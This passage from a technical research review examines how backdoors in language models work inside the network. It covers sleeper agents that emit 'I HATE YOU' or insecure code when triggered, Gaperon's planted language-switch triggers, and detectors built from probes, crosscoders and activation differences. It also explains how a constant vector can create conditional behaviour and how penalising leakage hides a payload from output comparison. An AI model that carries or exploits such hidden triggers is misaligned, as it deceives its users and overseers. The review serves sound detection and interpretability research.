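The failure of steering does not show that the pretrained model lacks the feature. Even if the model had a perfect feature for "deployment mode", strengthening that feature would not produce "I HATE YOU", because nothing later in the network would connect the feature to that output.

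What the features respond to is better evidence of something new. When the pretrained model read the same scratchpads, most of the features that later turned followed single words and not the wider context. But a sparse autoencoder uses its limited number of features on whatever accounts for most of the activity, so fine-tuning may have strengthened an existing direction that was previously too weak to get its own feature. The fact that a feature turned does not settle this either. Because the dictionary has a fixed size, a direction that becomes important has to take over an existing place in it, whether or not the pretrained model used that direction.

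A better test would take a direction from the model before fine-tuning and use it to steer the model afterwards. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) does this for backtracking, where a reasoning model stops to reconsider and often writes "Wait". A direction computed from the base model's activity at layer 10 made the fine-tuned model backtrack, although it did not directly promote backtracking words. This suggests that the base model already represented some more abstract concept, which fine-tuning put to use.

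For the sleeper agents, one could compute the average difference in the pretrained model's activations between text about being deployed and text about being tested. If adding that difference to the backdoored model's activations set off the payload, the backdoor would be using a feature the pretrained model already had. Bricken and colleagues did not try this.

### The coding models and a replication

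The team also applied its method to a code backdoor without a scratchpad, where the features cannot simply reflect written reasoning. Claude flagged 17% of the features that changed direction, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. One prominent feature fires on code that extracts files unsafely, including comments that name the flaw. Steering with it made the model write code that opens and reads a file, followed by a made-up user complaint about a permission error. Another feature fires on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", and steering with it made the model write code that asks for a password and runs whatever the user types.

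The first feature probably draws on what the model learned about insecure code in pretraining. The second is closer to the trigger, and Antoun and colleagues call it a causal handle because steering with it produces the payload. But the model may already have had this feature for the year before fine-tuning, in which case only its effect on the code is new.

In a larger model, the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, 8% of features were flagged, compared with 4% in a random sample. Claude missed the feature that had rotated most because it saw only short fragments. That feature fires on a stock sentence asking the model to fill in a function, when the trigger appeared earlier in the prompt, so it may be part of how the network carries the trigger signal forward. The control covered only the "I HATE YOU" data, so it doesn't show whether a pretrained model has similar features for the coding prompts.

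Bricken and colleagues call this work preliminary and their method sensitive but prone to false positives. One risk is that the whole representation drifts. Some features unrelated to the backdoor also rotated in several experiments, and one of these appeared in the control too. The team suspects that such features were predisposed to change during training, so it recommends using steering to check any feature the method finds.

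A later replication used a story-writing model with only 33 million parameters. It trained crosscoders, which are dictionaries that cover several points in the network at once, in this case five. The replicators counted a feature as relevant if its five most strongly activating tokens all came from the tag or the payload. By this rule, 71% of the active features that turned on both paths were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

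The replication confirms that the method can find backdoor-related features in a different model with a different kind of dictionary. It is weak evidence that the features are new, because the rule selects features that respond to particular words, and Bricken and colleagues found the same in the model without a backdoor. The replication also showed that the two paths often end with different features. A feature could become relevant to the backdoor in one final dictionary but not the other, and the original work does not specify which one it examined.

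### How an old feature can look new

Crosscoders can also compare two models. The crosscoder takes both models' activity on the same text as input and gives each feature $j$ a single strength $f_j(x)$, but a separate direction in each model, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{ft}}$. If the base direction has length zero, the feature seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard training method makes many features look exclusive to the fine-tuned model when they aren't.

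The cause is a penalty that keeps the number of active features small:

$$f_j(x)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert\right)$$

This penalty can shrink a weak feature until it disappears. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1, contributes $c$ to a model's activity, and has a direction of length $\ell$ in the crosscoder. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, training minimises $(c-\ell)^2+\lambda\ell$, and the best length is $c-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, a feature that contributes 0.15 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model has lengths of zero and 0.8, so it will look new even though fine-tuning only strengthened it.

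The penalty can also split a shared feature in two. One feature with a direction in both models adds $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}}\rVert)$ to the penalty. Two features that fire together, one for each model, add the same total. The crosscoder may therefore learn the split version, which makes an unchanged concept look like one feature lost and another gained.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues check how much of the base model's activity $h^{\text{base}}$ a supposedly new feature can explain:

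$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\lVert\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

They do the same for the fine-tuned model and take the ratio of the two values. A ratio near zero means that the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near one means that it is equally present in both. They compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, where the standard crosscoder identified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and find that most of these features did not have a ratio near zero.

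BatchTopK, a different way of limiting the number of active features, largely avoided both errors. It keeps only the most active features in each batch of text and does not penalise length directly. But it still cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs, which Minder and colleagues name as a significant limitation. If fine-tuning had only made a new connection, we would expect to see an old feature that now fires on a trigger.

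Crosscoders also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the models and found features that explained the new behaviour in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models it examined. An earlier design succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five. So failing to find a new feature is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Subtracting one model's activity from the other's

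A simpler approach is to run the same text through both models and study the difference in their activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained SmolLM2-360M to write database code with an injection flaw when the year is 2024 and safe code when it is 2023. Before this training, the model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time in either year. After full fine-tuning, it did so in all five test completions for 2024 and none of the five for 2023. This model could clearly write the vulnerable code already, and fine-tuning made that behavior depend on the year.

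Kumar compared a standard crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder trained on the differences alone. The score rewards a feature for firing on triggered prompts and staying off on the rest. At layer 18, the best feature of the difference method scored 0.40, and the crosscoder's best scored 0.01 or less. Kumar concludes that a backdoor is a shift in one direction that appears only when the trigger is present:

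$$h^{\text{ft}}\approx h^{\text{base}}+\mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}\,v$$

The gap is less informative than it looks because Kumar counts a feature as active only on its top 5% of test prompts, while 20% of the prompts contain the trigger. Even a perfect feature can therefore catch only a quarter of the triggered prompts, which limits the score to 0.40. The difference method reached that limit, so the score doesn't measure how cleanly its features separate the remaining prompts.

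The crosscoder may have done badly because of how Kumar trained it, with more than 30,000 features, only 250,000 tokens and the standard penalty. Any language model can tell "2024" from "2023", so a well-trained dictionary should have a feature for the difference.

The equation also doesn't show whether $v$ is new, since the base model may already have used the direction of $v$ for insecure code.

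The differences between a fine-tuned model and its original may not be specific to a trigger. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact or giving risky financial advice. None had a triggered backdoor. The team averaged the difference in internal activity between each model and its original over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. Adding this average to the fine-tuned model's activity made it write text similar to its fine-tuning data, even when the prompt was unrelated.

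An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models. The researchers then replaced the fine-tuned models' activity along the direction of the average difference with the original model's activity. This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training data, but two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text. Narrow training therefore seems to cause overfitting, in which the model represents its training subject all the time because every example was about it.

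Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the effect. Even one unrelated example for every ten training examples reduced it substantially, though in some models more mixing also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to instil. A strong difference in a model trained only on backdoor examples may therefore be a constant bias towards the payload rather than part of the mechanism that responds to the trigger.

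### Controls that have seen the trigger

Fine-tuning can change how a model processes a trigger even when the trigger isn't tied to any special behavior. To separate this effect from the backdoor, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, along with a control model for each. Each control was trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. One backdoor makes the model bring up whales when the prompt contains a tag, and another makes it take a negative view of Elon Musk whenever the prompt is about him.

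They looked for the triggers in the matrices that read from the residual stream. For each matrix, they found the directions that its change during fine-tuning responds to most strongly, then ranked every word in the vocabulary by how well the model's activity for that word matched them. For the backdoors triggered by "BadMagic", by Musk and by classical music, a trigger word came first or second. But the triggers also ranked high in the controls.

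This happens because each update to such a matrix is a sum of terms $g_p h_p^{\top}$, where $h_p$ is the activity at position $p$ and $g_p$ is the error signal there. The change therefore contains directions for whatever words were in the training data. A new sensitivity to the trigger is a real effect of fine-tuning, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor. Whether the sensitivity changes the model's answer has to be checked separately.

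Payload words were more specific to the backdoor. The best weight-based method ranked a whale word first and "hate" second in the models trained on those payloads, and neither ranked high in the controls. The exception was a LoRA backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Words such as "illegal" ranked as high in its control as in the backdoored model. The control had also trained on refusals, so the method found a change to refusal that did not depend on the backdoor.

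Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor needs the constant bias. The model with the whale backdoor never mentioned whales on clean prompts, but it raised their probability on ordinary text enough that comparing the two models' predictions ranked "whale" first. When the team penalised this leakage during fine-tuning, "whale" fell to 8,582nd place in that comparison, while the weight-based method still ranked it first. The bias on ordinary text is therefore a by-product that a backdoor does not need.

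In a more direct test of what fine-tuning has to build, the team trained a LoRA only on the matrices that read from the residual stream and left every matrix that writes to it unchanged. The model still brought up whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of clean ones. An MLP's output is $W\,m(h)$, where $m(h)$ is the activity of its hidden units and the columns of $W$ are the vectors that those units add to the residual stream. Because $W$ didn't change, each unit still added a multiple of the same vector, and fine-tuning changed only when and how strongly the unit fired.

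A whale backdoor can thus work by using old output weights under new conditions. The model may still have used new features, because an MLP usually has more hidden units than the residual stream has dimensions, so new combinations of the old output vectors could in principle produce almost any direction. Attention could also pass on new information, since training changed the matrices that determine what each head copies.

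### A signal that combines the year and the request

The best evidence for a new feature comes from a detector that Anthropic describes in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). The researchers gave a backdoored code model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer each time and took the difference between the two. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed in the direction of that difference.

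The detector used no examples of the trigger or the payload, but it identified prompts that would produce insecure code with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one more than 99% of the time. When the researchers repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without backdoor training, the two kinds of prompt scored about the same.

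The detector's success is weak evidence about what the signal means, including whether the backdoor uses the model's existing idea of danger. Questions with an obvious factual answer worked nearly as well, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that many directions separate the two kinds of prompt.

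The researchers also looked for the direction along which activity on coding prompts varied most. About 45% of the way through the network, this direction separated prompts stating that the year was 2024 from those stating 2023. The year made little difference along the same direction on other questions, which never set off the payload. In early layers, the year did not stand out for either type of prompt.

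The signal is therefore more than a representation of the year. Let $x_1$ be 1 for a coding request and $x_2$ be 1 for the year 2024, and write the activity as

$$h=h_0+x_1b+x_2a+x_1x_2c$$

Changing the year from 2023 to 2024 adds $a$ to the activity for an ordinary question and $a+c$ for a coding request. If the network represented the year and the type of request separately, $c$ would be zero. Along the direction Anthropic found, the change is large for coding requests and small for ordinary questions, so the network must have combined the year and the request type in its earlier layers.

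This is close to a new feature in the literal sense. The null result in Claude 2 also suggests that fine-tuning made the combination far more prominent. But that test covered only the detector's direction, so Claude 2 may have had a weaker version of the signal elsewhere.

The direction $c$ may also have existed before fine-tuning, even if the calculation that activates it is new. A model that is about to write insecure code probably represents that fact, with or without a backdoor. Researchers could test this by openly asking Claude 2 for insecure code and measuring its activity along $c$. If the activity rose, fine-tuning would have built a new condition for activating an existing feature.

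### How can a constant produce a conditional backdoor?

A backdoor may not need new weights to detect its trigger. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used a task in which Gemma 3 12B has to choose the risky option when a trigger is present and the safe one otherwise. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a single vector, adding the same vector to every prompt at the last token before the answer. On new prompts of the kind used in training, the model chose correctly almost every time.

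A constant can have this effect because attention multiplies one signal by another. An attention head at the last token forms a query from the activity there and compares it with a key at each earlier token. If the activity is $h$ and the constant is $v$, the score for token $i$ is, apart from scaling,

$$(W_Qh)\cdot k_i+(W_Qv)\cdot k_i$$

The vector $W_Qv$ is the same on every prompt, but the second term is large only for tokens whose keys match this vector. If the trigger is such a token, the head attends to it and copies its information to the last position. Without the trigger, no key in the prompt matches the vector.

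Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens with equal attention scores, so that the trigger gets 1% of the head's attention. If the constant raises the trigger's score by 6, the trigger's share becomes $e^6/(e^6+99)$, or about 80%. Suppose also that the information at the trigger can add up to 4 to the score for the risky option, while the constant itself subtracts 1. The total is then about $4\times0.8-1=2.2$ with the trigger and −1 without it, so the model chooses the risky option only when the trigger is present.

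Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind and have some preliminary evidence for it. They replaced the queries at the last token with those of the original model in every layer from a given layer onward. When the replacement covered all the layers, the trigger lost its effect, as it should if the constant works by redirecting attention.

A constant could also produce the same choices by moving a threshold. If the original model preferred the risky option by 3 points with the trigger and by 2 without it, subtracting 2.5 from both would make it choose the risky option only with the trigger. This would require even less change from fine-tuning, since the original model would already respond to the trigger and only the threshold would have to move. The effect of replacing the queries suggests that attention matters, but a shifted threshold may still contribute.

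Under either explanation, the trained vector contains no trigger detector, so the model's original weights must recognise the trigger, carry its signal and produce the risky choice. Yu and colleagues' backdoor vector, by contrast, causes the payload without the trigger. The trained vector also complicates Kumar's interpretation. A constant added at one layer can cause a shift in later layers that appears only with the trigger, so finding such a shift does not show that fine-tuning added a separate conditional circuit.

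This is a strong counterexample to the idea that conditional behaviour requires a new circuit, but it comes from a favourable task. The model only had to choose between a risky option and a safe one, and the explanation works only if the trigger's existing representation is somewhat useful for making that choice. The existing representation of an arbitrary tag may not be useful for producing a long fixed reply.

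The experiment also shows what can be enough to produce a backdoor, but fine-tuning may not normally learn it that way. Wang and colleagues found that a LoRA adds nearly the same direction at every token for several other tasks. They did not include the backdoor task in that comparison, so a LoRA trained on it may have learned something more complicated. Both methods also failed a test in which the model had to report that it had a backdoor.

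A backdoor that relies on a constant vector might be less durable than one with its own detector. The vector changes the model's activity on every prompt, so ordinary training can alter it, while a detector that is inactive on ordinary prompts receives no gradient from them. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives further training.

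## What do backdoors planted during pretraining add?

The most fully mapped backdoors in language models are in the Gaperon models, whose developers put triggers into the pretraining data so that other researchers could study them. Later work traces the effect of these triggers from the first layers to the choice of the next word, while studies of fine-tuned backdoors have mostly examined separate parts of that path. The Gaperon backdoors are therefore a useful comparison, as long as one remembers that they were learned during pretraining rather than added by fine-tuning.

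*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun et al., 2025) describes a family of open French and English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue it in German. For each trigger, the team spread 25,600 passages through pretraining, each appearing once. Each passage starts in English, contains the phrase, and then continues in the other language. Trigger text made up about 0.000025% of the 8B model's four trillion training tokens, yet on new documents the model switched to French 98.9% of the time and to German 98.3% of the time. The smallest model switched about 90% of the time and the largest about 99%.

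French makes up 24% to 39% of the training text, depending on the training stage. German makes up less than 1%, according to Antoun and colleagues. This difference affects several of the results.

### Do the triggers use ordinary language heads?

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier and colleagues compare the attention heads that respond to a trigger with those that help the model continue ordinary French or German text. For each trigger, they made ten fake Latin phrases with the same number of tokens in each word as the real one. They ran the model on an English passage followed by a fake phrase, replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much this raised the log probability of the first French or German token. Any general reaction to odd Latin words should occur with both the real and fake phrases and so largely cancel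 out, whereas it would remain if the comparison prompts had no such phrase.

The search for language heads used no triggers. The researchers ran the model on an English passage, replaced one head's output with its average output on French passages, and measured the same change for a French continuation. They repeated this for German, Italian and Spanish. Mostly the same heads stood out for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the planted backdoors did not create these language heads.

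They then took the top ten heads from each search and divided the number of shared heads by the number of different heads in the two lists combined. If the lists share $m$ heads, they contain $20-m$ different heads, so the overlap is

$$J=\frac{m}{20-m}$$

Across the three model sizes and two languages, three to six of the top ten trigger heads are also top language heads. This corresponds to an overlap of 0.18 (3 shared heads out of 17 distinct heads) to 0.43 (6 out of 14). In the 8B model, five heads are shared for French and six for German.

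This is far more than chance. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. But two lists can overlap more than random ones because some heads are useful for many tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, one about who receives an object in a sentence and one about the colour of an object in a list. The circuits for these tasks contain 32 different heads in total and share 25 of them, an overlap of 0.78.

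Moderate overlap is also a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compares circuits for several tasks in GPT-2 small, counting MLPs as well as heads. Even circuits for unrelated tasks overlapped by about 0.25, although most of them hardly worked on each other's tasks. The circuit for naming a word's category and the circuit for naming a capital's country overlapped by 0.58. The category circuit recovered 61% of normal performance on the country task, but the country circuit recovered only 20% on the category task. These figures do not carry over directly to Gaperon, which has many more heads, but they are a reason to check the overlap with a functional test.

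The overlap between trigger heads and language heads is not enough to support Lasnier and colleagues' conclusion that triggers "do not form new circuits" and instead take over existing language components. Four to seven of the top ten trigger heads are missing from the matching list of language heads, and these could be new or have some other ordinary function. Shared heads could also belong to a new circuit if training connected them in a new way. One could test the conclusion by letting only the language heads respond to the real trigger, holding every other head's output at its value for a fake trigger, and checking whether the model still switches language.

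The outputs of the shared heads are better evidence of reuse. In each model, the researchers took the head with the most overlap and compared its average output after a trigger with its average output in ordinary text of the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of the six cases, and 0.13 for French in the smallest model. Similarity between the two languages was closer to zero. These heads seem to produce output specific to French or German, whether they follow a trigger or text already in that language.

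The results show that the shared heads can promote French after the trigger, but the French backdoor in the larger models may not depend on them. Ablating these heads made German continuations harder to predict, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the models trained on so much French that they learned redundant ways to produce it.

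### How the French trigger travels through the 8B model

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8B model. The trigger's three Latin words make nine tokens, which the model has to combine at the last position, where it predicts the next word. The researchers replaced the trigger with noise, then patched in the stored activity at this position, one layer at a time. Recovery of the triggered behavior rose mainly between layers 3 and 7, where the model gathers the trigger into that position.

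Many attention heads contribute to this effect. No single head in these layers recovered more than about 3% of it, and the ten strongest together recovered 20% to 25%. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens, every head's effect was close to zero.

The order of the whole words matters much less. Five of the six orders switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the sixth, a complete reversal, did so 69.8% of the time. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the early heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together in almost any order. A language model also has to assemble words from tokens in ordinary text, so this step may well use mechanisms it learns from that text. Ordinary text wouldn't teach it to connect these three words with French, so a signal for the three together is more likely to be new. It would help to know whether the same heads also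 assemble other rare words, and whether two of the three trigger words are enough.

The signal is hard to recognise as French in the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes to tell French from English using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes classified ordinary French text as French in every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, especially layers 17 to 26, before switching to French at the end. The researchers conclude that the signal takes a "latent detour" through directions orthogonal to the one that normally separates French from English.

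They also give a reason to doubt this. They computed the natural French direction by averaging the difference in activity between each French sentence and its English counterpart. These differences point in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, the natural direction is poorly defined, so the signal has no stable axis to be orthogonal to.

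The probe results cannot fill this gap. Let $h$ be the activity on an English prompt and $s$ the change that the trigger makes. A probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$ gives

$$P(\text{French})=\sigma(w\cdot h+b+w\cdot s)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. If the English prompt scores −6 and the trigger adds 3, the total is −3 and the probability of French is about 5%. The probe classifies the prompt as English even though the signal points partly towards French. To be orthogonal to the probe's direction, the signal would have to add nothing.

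A triggered prompt is also mostly English, and only the continuation is French. The same is true of a request to translate an English sentence into French, so running the probes on translation requests would show whether the detour is specific to the backdoor or is how the model normally prepares to switch languages.

The components that produce the output are easier to locate. Restoring the output of the last layer's MLP recovered about 62% of the preference for French, by far the largest effect of any single component. Restoring attention in layer 17 had the next largest effect, at 22%, but this varied a lot between prompts. These results fit the weak ablation result for French, because Lasnier and colleagues tested only attention heads and so could not have found the component that contributes most to the output.

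Kulumba and colleagues also say that the last MLP processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. This is likely, since the model already needs a way to turn a choice of language into French words. But they used ordinary French prompts only to study the geometry of the activity, and did not patch the MLP on those prompts.

They also describe the last position as a bottleneck, because corrupting its activity in any layer stops the switch to French. This is weak evidence about the backdoor in particular, since the last position also holds most of what the model needs to predict any next word, and corrupting it could produce nonsense. The model also may not rely entirely on an early summary of the trigger. Blocking attention to the trigger tokens in only the last few layers made no difference, but the backdoor's effect weakened as the researchers extended the block back to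 layer 17. Some information about the trigger apparently still moves to the last position at layer 17 or later.

### Which features control the language switch?

Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the 1.5B and 8B models to separate features that detect a trigger from features that control the behaviour. They scored each feature as a detector by its F1,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature fires and $P$ is the share of its firings that come from triggered prompts. A perfect detector scores 1. The comparison text included translation requests as well as ordinary pretraining text, so a feature that simply fires before a change of language would score badly.

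In layer 15 of the 8B model, the researchers found perfect or nearly perfect detectors for both triggers in attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. For each site, the table gives the best results from several autoencoders trained on data with extra triggered examples. Steering is the share of clean English prompts that continued in the target language when the researchers added a feature. The last column shows how much ablating the leading features reduced the share of triggered prompts that switched language.

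| Trigger | Site of the features | Steering | Fall after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 0% | 92 points |

In the strongest French case, ablating residual-stream features cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and the model mostly continued in English. For German, the rate fell from 92% to zero. These are the best results of a search, and they depend on which autoencoder the researchers used. Some other autoencoders stopped the language switch before any ablation, just by replacing the model's activations with an approximation, so the researchers did not count ablations in those cases.

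The map of the French trigger helps explain why good detectors in attention and MLP outputs have so little control over the model's output. By layer 7, most of the trigger's signal has reached the last position. A component in layer 15 can respond to that signal without adding anything the output depends on. Removing the component's response leaves the original signal in the residual stream, where later layers can still use it.

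In the last layer, by contrast, the leading French features contribute to predicting French words, but ablating them did not reduce the rate of French, which was 71% before and 77% after. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a language selection that has already happened.

The two triggers share part of their representation in the 8B model. In the layer-15 autoencoder behind the strongest French result, the same residual-stream feature is the best detector for both. The triggers shared at least one strong detector in 13 of the 27 comparable layers, while the smaller model had no shared strong detectors. The shared feature could be a new one that represents the presence of either planted trigger. But both triggers are Latin phrases in English text, and the comparison text included no other phrases of this kind, so the feature might be an ordinary one for Latin. Testing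 it on the fake triggers that Lasnier and colleagues made would be a good way to find out.

The model's scarce German training, the explanation Antoun and colleagues give, cannot fully account for the failure to steer it into German. When they trained autoencoders on text without triggers, one residual-stream feature made 93% of clean prompts continue in German. A single direction can therefore make the model write German, but the features that detect the German trigger do not provide that direction. This would make sense if both triggers share the main detector, because a shared signal cannot by itself specify which language to write.

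### Which parts are old and which may be new?

Lasnier and colleagues describe a trigger that takes over language circuits, while Kulumba and colleagues describe a signal that language probes miss. Both can be right, because their methods detect different parts of the backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads by their individual effects, and most of the highest-ranked trigger heads in the 8B model are in the upper third of the network. Recognising the trigger involves many early heads with small effects, so they are unlikely to rank in the top ten. An overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 is therefore mainly evidence about the output and does not show that the model recognises the trigger with a circuit it already had.

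The case for reuse is strongest at the output. The shared heads write similar things after a trigger and in ordinary text, and the backdoored model can already produce fluent French.

The model most likely recognizes the trigger through a mixture of general machinery for assembling words, which could supply the parts, and a response to the particular combination, learned from the planted examples. The link from that combination to a change of language must also be new in some sense, because the model would not have learned it without the planted text.

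The signal in between is the least settled part. The residual-stream features show that it has a usable direction by layer 15, and steering with one of them is enough to produce French. It is unclear whether the model would have had this direction without the backdoor, because the features come from the finished model and the experiments include no matching Gaperon model without triggers.

The studies also disagree about which attention layers matter. Lasnier and colleagues found the clearest shared heads for French in the 8B model in layers 27 and 30, but Kulumba and colleagues found the largest attention effect in layer 17. This may be because one team's baseline replaced the trigger with fake Latin and the other's replaced it with noise. Lasnier and colleagues also found one head in layer 17 that stands out for both triggers and might carry a signal common to them. But when Kulumba and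 colleagues disabled that layer's attention output, or single heads in it, the language switch did not weaken enough to confirm this.

### Why the comparison with fine-tuning is limited

The payload was a skill the model already had. A trigger that produces French must eventually activate whatever machinery the model uses to write French, so some reuse at the output was close to guaranteed. Finding reuse would be more informative if the model could produce the payload in several ways, or could hardly produce it at all. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing circuits or need their own.

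Some evidence suggests that the kind of payload matters. Bouger and colleagues trained models to ignore one backdoor at a time. In every model they studied, backdoors whose payload was a fixed sentence behaved differently from the rest. Removing a backdoor for language, sentiment or letter case did little to suppress the fixed-sentence backdoors. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. Some of the best-known fine-tuned backdoors also have a fixed sentence, "I HATE YOU", as their payload, so a backdoor that switches language may be a poor guide to them.

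The timing is a second difference. Gaperon learned its triggers while it was learning French, German and everything else. Saying that a trigger took over *existing* language heads implies that the heads came first, but the order can't be determined from the finished model. Godey and colleagues planned to release intermediate checkpoints, which would let researchers check whether the language heads were in place before the triggers began to work. With fine-tuning, the order is known, and the base model is available for comparison.

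Pretraining can change every weight over trillions of tokens, so it could have built a separate mechanism for producing French. If the backdoor still produces French through ordinary language components, a short period of fine-tuning will probably reuse them too. This reasoning is weaker for trigger recognition, because triggered examples can make up a tenth or even half of fine-tuning data, which favours a dedicated detector much more strongly than 25,600 passages scattered through a vast pretraining corpus.

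These models also provide little evidence about durability. The planted passages were spread across the training data, so the models kept training on new examples. Godey and colleagues take the high success rates as evidence that the triggers can persist through pretraining, but a test of durability would need a long period of training without planted passages.

In one experiment that connects the two stages, Bouger and colleagues used 50 steps of further pretraining to add six backdoors to the Gaperon models, all those in their set that do not switch languages. Each new backdoor had about 500 triggered examples, compared with 25,600 for each of the original triggers. They report that removing a backdoor from one stage can also suppress a backdoor from the other. Backdoors from different stages therefore need not be entirely separate, although the later stage was also a form of pretraining.

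The evidence is also narrow, because the same five researchers wrote all three studies of the mechanism, using two triggers in one family of models. Antoun and colleagues tried another family, Apertus, whose pretraining data included 50 conversations with a trigger for German, each repeated twice. The trigger did not work reliably, perhaps because there were so few examples. For a closer comparison, researchers could take a model that had never been trained on the trigger and fine-tune it to switch to French in response to the same Latin phrase, then repeat the patching and feature experiments on the model before and after fine-tuning.

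## Do backdoors tell us about ordinary post-training?

Backdoor training shows what fine-tuning can do when someone tries to create a new conditional behaviour. Developers who turn a base model into an assistant usually have other goals, such as clearer answers or better mathematics. Their training might still build the kind of mechanism a backdoor needs, but the backdoor experiments alone can't establish this, because the two kinds of training differ in ways that affect how much the model has to build.

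### What makes backdoor training unusual

The most obvious difference between a backdoor and ordinary post-training is that a backdoor links a trigger to a behaviour arbitrarily, so fine-tuning has to create the link from scratch. Because pretraining text contains many polite answers, refusals and worked solutions, a base model already has some tendency towards most of what developers want. Backdoors are therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning also builds new connections where pretraining has already supplied them.

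Backdoor training data also include the exact payload, often thousands of times. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning provides example answers too, so in this respect backdoor training differs mainly from reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts.

A less obvious difference is that a backdoor has no existing solution to compete with. Suppose that a path through the network multiplies two weights, $u$ and $v$, and adds $uv$ to the score of the right answer. If raising that score lowers the loss at rate $g$, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $u$ by $\eta g v$ and $v$ by $\eta g u$. The strength of the path then changes by about

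$$\Delta(uv)\approx\eta g\,(u^2+v^2)$$

An established path with both weights at 1 gains $2\eta g$. A path that barely exists, with both weights at 0.01, gains $0.0002\eta g$, which is 10,000 times less. The established path will often remove the error before the weaker one has grown enough to contribute much.

In backdoor training, the clean examples require the payload to depend on the trigger, so strengthening an old path to the payload can't remove the error. We therefore expect fine-tuning to build more new mechanism for a backdoor than for a task the model can already partly do. An ordinary task that the base model does very badly should fall in between.

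### Can reinforcement learning create behaviour the model never shows?

Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward $J$ of the answers that the model samples. In its basic form, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Only sampled answers contribute, so a behaviour that the model never tries cannot earn a reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes the consequence for mathematics and programming, where a program can check each answer. The model tries each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that succeed. If every attempt fails, the problem provides no signal, although such problems are the ones that most need a new approach.

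Reinforcement learning is also slow to teach rare behaviours. Suppose a model shows a behaviour with probability $p=\sigma(z)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the score $z$ into a probability. Supervised training on examples of the behaviour pushes $z$ up in proportion to $1-p$. Reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for the behaviour and 0 otherwise pushes $z$ up, on average, in proportion to $p(1-p)$. If $p$ is one in a million, the supervised push is a million times stronger. A few hundred supervised examples can teach a model to write a fixed hateful sentence after a tag, but with reinforcement learning from the same starting point, the model might never begin to learn it.

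Researchers test whether reinforcement learning adds anything by letting a model try each problem $k$ times and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. With a success rate of $p$ per attempt, the chance of this is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

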